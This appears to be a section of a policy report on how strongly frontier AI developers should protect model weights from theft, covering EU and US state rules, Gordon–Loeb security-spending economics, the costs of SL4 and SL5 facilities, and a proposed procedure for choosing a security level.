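The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to basing security requirements on who the attackers are. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can do so to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who lack state backing, and must take their models' capabilities into account. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. The chatbot in the second example would be exempt if the free model were slightly better.

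California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how strong that protection must be. A theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a quiet theft by a spy agency. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently didn't exceed that threshold.

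New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Neither state sets a RAND security level, so a developer that has met all its legal duties may still not know whether it needs SL2 or SL4.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

A company might answer that question by comparing the cost of security with the loss it prevents. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model for doing so in 2002. Let v be the chance of a loss if the company spends nothing more on security, L the size of the loss, and S(z) the chance that remains after it spends z. The company should choose z to make its total cost as small as possible:

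S(z) × L + z

A firm should stop spending on security when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending always reduces the risk, with diminishing returns, and that unlimited spending would drive the risk toward zero. For two broad families of such curves, they proved that the best amount to spend, z, is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL.

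A simple curve shows where 1/e comes from. If S(z) = v × e⁻ᵏᶻ, where k measures how effective the spending is, the best amount to spend is ln(kvL) / k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x) / x, where x = kvL. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e.

With a 10 percent chance of losing $5 billion, the expected loss is $500 million and the ceiling is about $184 million. The company should usually spend less than that, depending on how well security works:

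| Spending that cuts the remaining risk by 63% | Best total spending | Risk that remains | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $115 million | 1% | $50 million |
| $100 million | $161 million | 2% | $100 million |
| $184 million | $184 million | 3.7% | $184 million |
| $400 million | $89 million | 8% | $400 million |
| $500 million or more | Nothing | 10% | $500 million |

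The last two rows show that when protection is very expensive, a company that considers only its own finances should mostly accept the risk of theft.

The 1/e limit doesn't always hold. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed a curve that satisfies Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but under which it is worth spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the share can come close to 100 percent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

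High security may well fail to meet that condition. Isolating a network from the internet protects it much less if one connection remains, so the last dollar spent may add more protection than the first hundred million. In an extreme case, a $450 million system might remove the whole $500 million expected loss once complete but do nothing until then. That system would be worth buying, even at 90 percent of the expected loss.

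The model also treats the chance of attack as fixed, but a thief can respond to better security by trying harder or by robbing someone else. The ceiling also depends on a guess at v, the chance of a theft. It is $37 million if v is 2 percent and $552 million if v is 30 percent. A developer can't tell from the public record of weight theft which is closer to the truth.

### When the public bears most of the harm

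L includes only what the company itself would lose. Suppose the same theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, perhaps because the thief uses the model to attack hospitals and power grids. The $45 billion doesn't enter the company's calculation, so under the conditions in the third row of the table, it still spends $184 million and leaves a 3.7 percent risk.

If the company counted all $50 billion, it would spend about $607 million and reduce the risk to 0.37 percent. The additional spending of about $420 million would save the public about $1.5 billion in expected harm but save the company only about $166 million. A company that did this voluntarily would give up more than $250 million. In a 2015 extension of their model, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues found that the ceiling becomes 37 percent of the combined private and public losses, which is $1.84 billion here.

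Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in a company's AI system to exploit in a war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. Competition reduces that incentive further, because a company falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security.

Some outside pressure is therefore necessary. A law could make developers liable for the harm a stolen model causes, but a $45 billion claim would bankrupt most of them, and investigators might never trace the harm to the theft. Requiring or subsidizing a minimum level of security seems more practical.

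### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nevo's proposal for a national sprint puts the cost of SL5 at roughly "tens of billions" of dollars for a full-scale secure facility for frontier AI. Nevo gives no estimate for SL4. The US government would own the facility and run it with private companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It would first study feasibility, then set up small pilots that can run models but not train them. The sprint would also pay for safer software, tamper-resistant hardware and better vetting of staff over two to three years.

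Tens of billions of dollars is far above the ceiling in the example. Under the 1/e limit, spending $20 billion on security could be justified only if the expected loss were at least $54 billion. But much of that money would presumably buy chips and buildings that a developer needs anyway. If security accounted for a tenth of the $20 billion, the expected loss would need to be only about $5.4 billion, which is plausible for a leading lab.

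Slower research could burden a developer more than the cost of the buildings. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, where only tested and signed code can run. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from sending the weights out. Staff would have to carry any transfer above that limit between enclaves on encrypted drives. Developers may want to train one model across several data centers, and these restrictions may make that impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might still work if couriers exchanged updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

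Incoming data would cause delays too, because staff would have to hold all of it and screen it for material planted to sabotage the model. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect such material.

Few measurements exist of how much security slows developers down. Anthropic hasn't published how much its prototype isolated environments slowed its staff. It plans to start by running finished models in isolation, which should disrupt staff less than isolating research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent to computing costs. This is a loose comparison because the monitoring is meant to catch misbehavior by the models, and protection against theft could cost much more or less.

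Some of the work also has to begin years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep weights encrypted except inside the chip, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' commercial security models exclude physical attacks. A developer has to ask for this stronger protection while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. The task force behind the standard also wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding they need it.

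The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is the situation the SL5 standard is mainly written for. Anthropic has set a target date of July 1, 2027 for its own broad program of security improvements.

### The price of a six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic showed that it would give up some time for security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter asked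 whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

If the next model would raise Anthropic's $65 billion annual revenue by 20 percent, the six-week delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion in revenue. Counted entirely as security spending, that would be within the 1/e limit only if the expected loss were above $4 billion. Part of the delay was for alignment, but Anthropic still seems to fear a bigger loss than the one in the example, or to be counting harm to other people.

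OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 engineers to its safety team and to replace software from other companies with its own code. Replacing that software would close the kind of route that Cathedral used in October, but Anthropic's new code will also have flaws, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

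### Whether anyone can stop a top state

Some people, whom former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls "security doomers," think all this effort would be wasted. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* sets out their case before replying to it. They argue that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. They point to the Stuxnet operation, which succeeded against Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz at a reported cost of about $1 billion, and to Chinese hackers' theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US government.

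The doomers also argue that strong security could destroy the research lead it is meant to protect. Requiring security clearances would shut out many researchers from abroad. Researchers who can't discuss their work make slower progress, and the most frustrated may leave for a competitor. If a company cut its research speed in half, its models would soon not be worth stealing. Some people who accept this argument would rather deter theft with threats.

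Brundage agrees that a company can't protect everything. A training method fits in a sentence, and any employee can remember it. But weights are enormous and almost nobody needs direct access to them, so a developer could keep them in something like a vault that lets only certain kinds of data in and out. Brundage points to nuclear weapons and the master keys behind secure websites, which organizations protect well and can still use. The goal is to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them.

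Making theft cost more than training is a good goal against attackers who could recreate the model. Russia can't, so stealing may remain its only way to get a frontier model, even if the theft costs several times what the training did. Brundage was also writing in early 2025, before research suggested that a thief might compress the files before sending them out, so developers may need a stricter limit on outgoing data than the original file size suggests.

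Nuclear weapons and master keys are also easier to protect because their owners rarely use them, whereas a frontier model answers millions of questions a day. An unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers is closer to Brundage's examples, and it is also the model that states want most. Pessimists about security are probably right that nobody can make a whole AI company secure against a top state in the next year or two, but they have a much weaker case that nobody can protect one set of files in one building.

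Brundage and Nevo both want the government to help pay. Public research on secure chips and shared software would benefit every developer, including those too small to do the work themselves. The main objection is that taxpayers would subsidize some of the richest companies in the world. This is a reasonable objection to funding data centers, which the companies could pay for, but it applies less to basic research and to tests by intelligence agencies, which no company could buy. Public money would also come with public control, and some developers may not want the government to own the building where their best model runs.

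### Choosing a level

The procedure below is this report's own proposal and combines value, accessibility and guardianship. A developer should apply it to each model separately, because the same company may hold both a model that nobody would steal and one that spy agencies want.

1. Compare the model with the best one that anyone can download. If the free model is at least as good for every purpose that matters to a thief, SL2 is enough to protect the weights from theft.
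2. Otherwise, find the strongest attacker who would make a serious effort. Plan for OC3 if a gang could profit from extortion or a competitor could recruit an employee. Plan for OC4 if the model could be among the hundred or so things a leading state would most like to steal this year, since that is roughly how many such operations it can run. Plan for OC5 if the model could be among its top handful of targets.
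3. Start with the security level of the same number, and apply it everywhere the weights are. If a cloud provider can't meet the level, remove the copy.
4. Count only defenses that have survived a realistic test. Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to check how well labs protect their weights. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials.
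5. If a theft could kill many people, go up one level even if the likely attackers don't call for it. If the developer can't afford that, the government has a reason to pay or to stop the model from being built.

Applied to the five kinds of developer that differ most in whom they attract, the procedure gives roughly these results:

| Developer | Level to start from | Raise it when | Lower it when |
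|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with an unreleased model | SL4 | The model can automate AI research or gives states a unique military or intelligence ability (SL5) | Free models catch up after its release |
| Closed developer some months behind | SL3 | Good free models stop appearing, or it takes the lead in something a state wants (SL4) | A free model matches its own (SL2) |
| Small firm with a specialized model | SL3 | The model has military uses or could help make weapons (SL4) | A free model does the same job (SL2) |
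| Open-weight developer before release | SL2, with checks against tampering | It decides to keep the model private | It publishes the weights, though the official copy still needs protection from tampering |
| Cloud host | The level of the most sensitive model it holds | A customer brings a more sensitive model | That model leaves |

Outside reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which by this standard is at least one level too low for their best unreleased models. The companies can't close the gap quickly, but they can make it less dangerous by keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people read them, and delaying the training of any model they can't yet protect. Small pilot facilities of the kind Nevo proposes could also hold a model that turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous after training.

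If a theft would cost a small firm $20 million and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the Gordon–Loeb ceiling on its security spending is about $740,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of SL4. The firm's best option is probably to rent space from a host that already has the necessary security.

A developer has to decide to raise its security level before it needs the protection. If SL5 takes six months to switch on, the developer should decide at least six months before it expects to have a model that requires SL5, and construction has to start years earlier. Forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, so it makes sense to start early on whatever takes longest and costs least to abandon, such as negotiating with chip makers.

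Lowering the level requires more care, because a developer that restores its defenses later can't get back weights that somebody copied in the meantime. Before it does so, the developer should check that the free model matches the closed one in each dangerous ability, since similar average scores can hide a lead of several months in hacking. It should also check whether the old weights would help an attacker get around a newer model's safeguards. If they wouldn't, it can move the old model to ordinary servers and keep its most secure ones for the next model.
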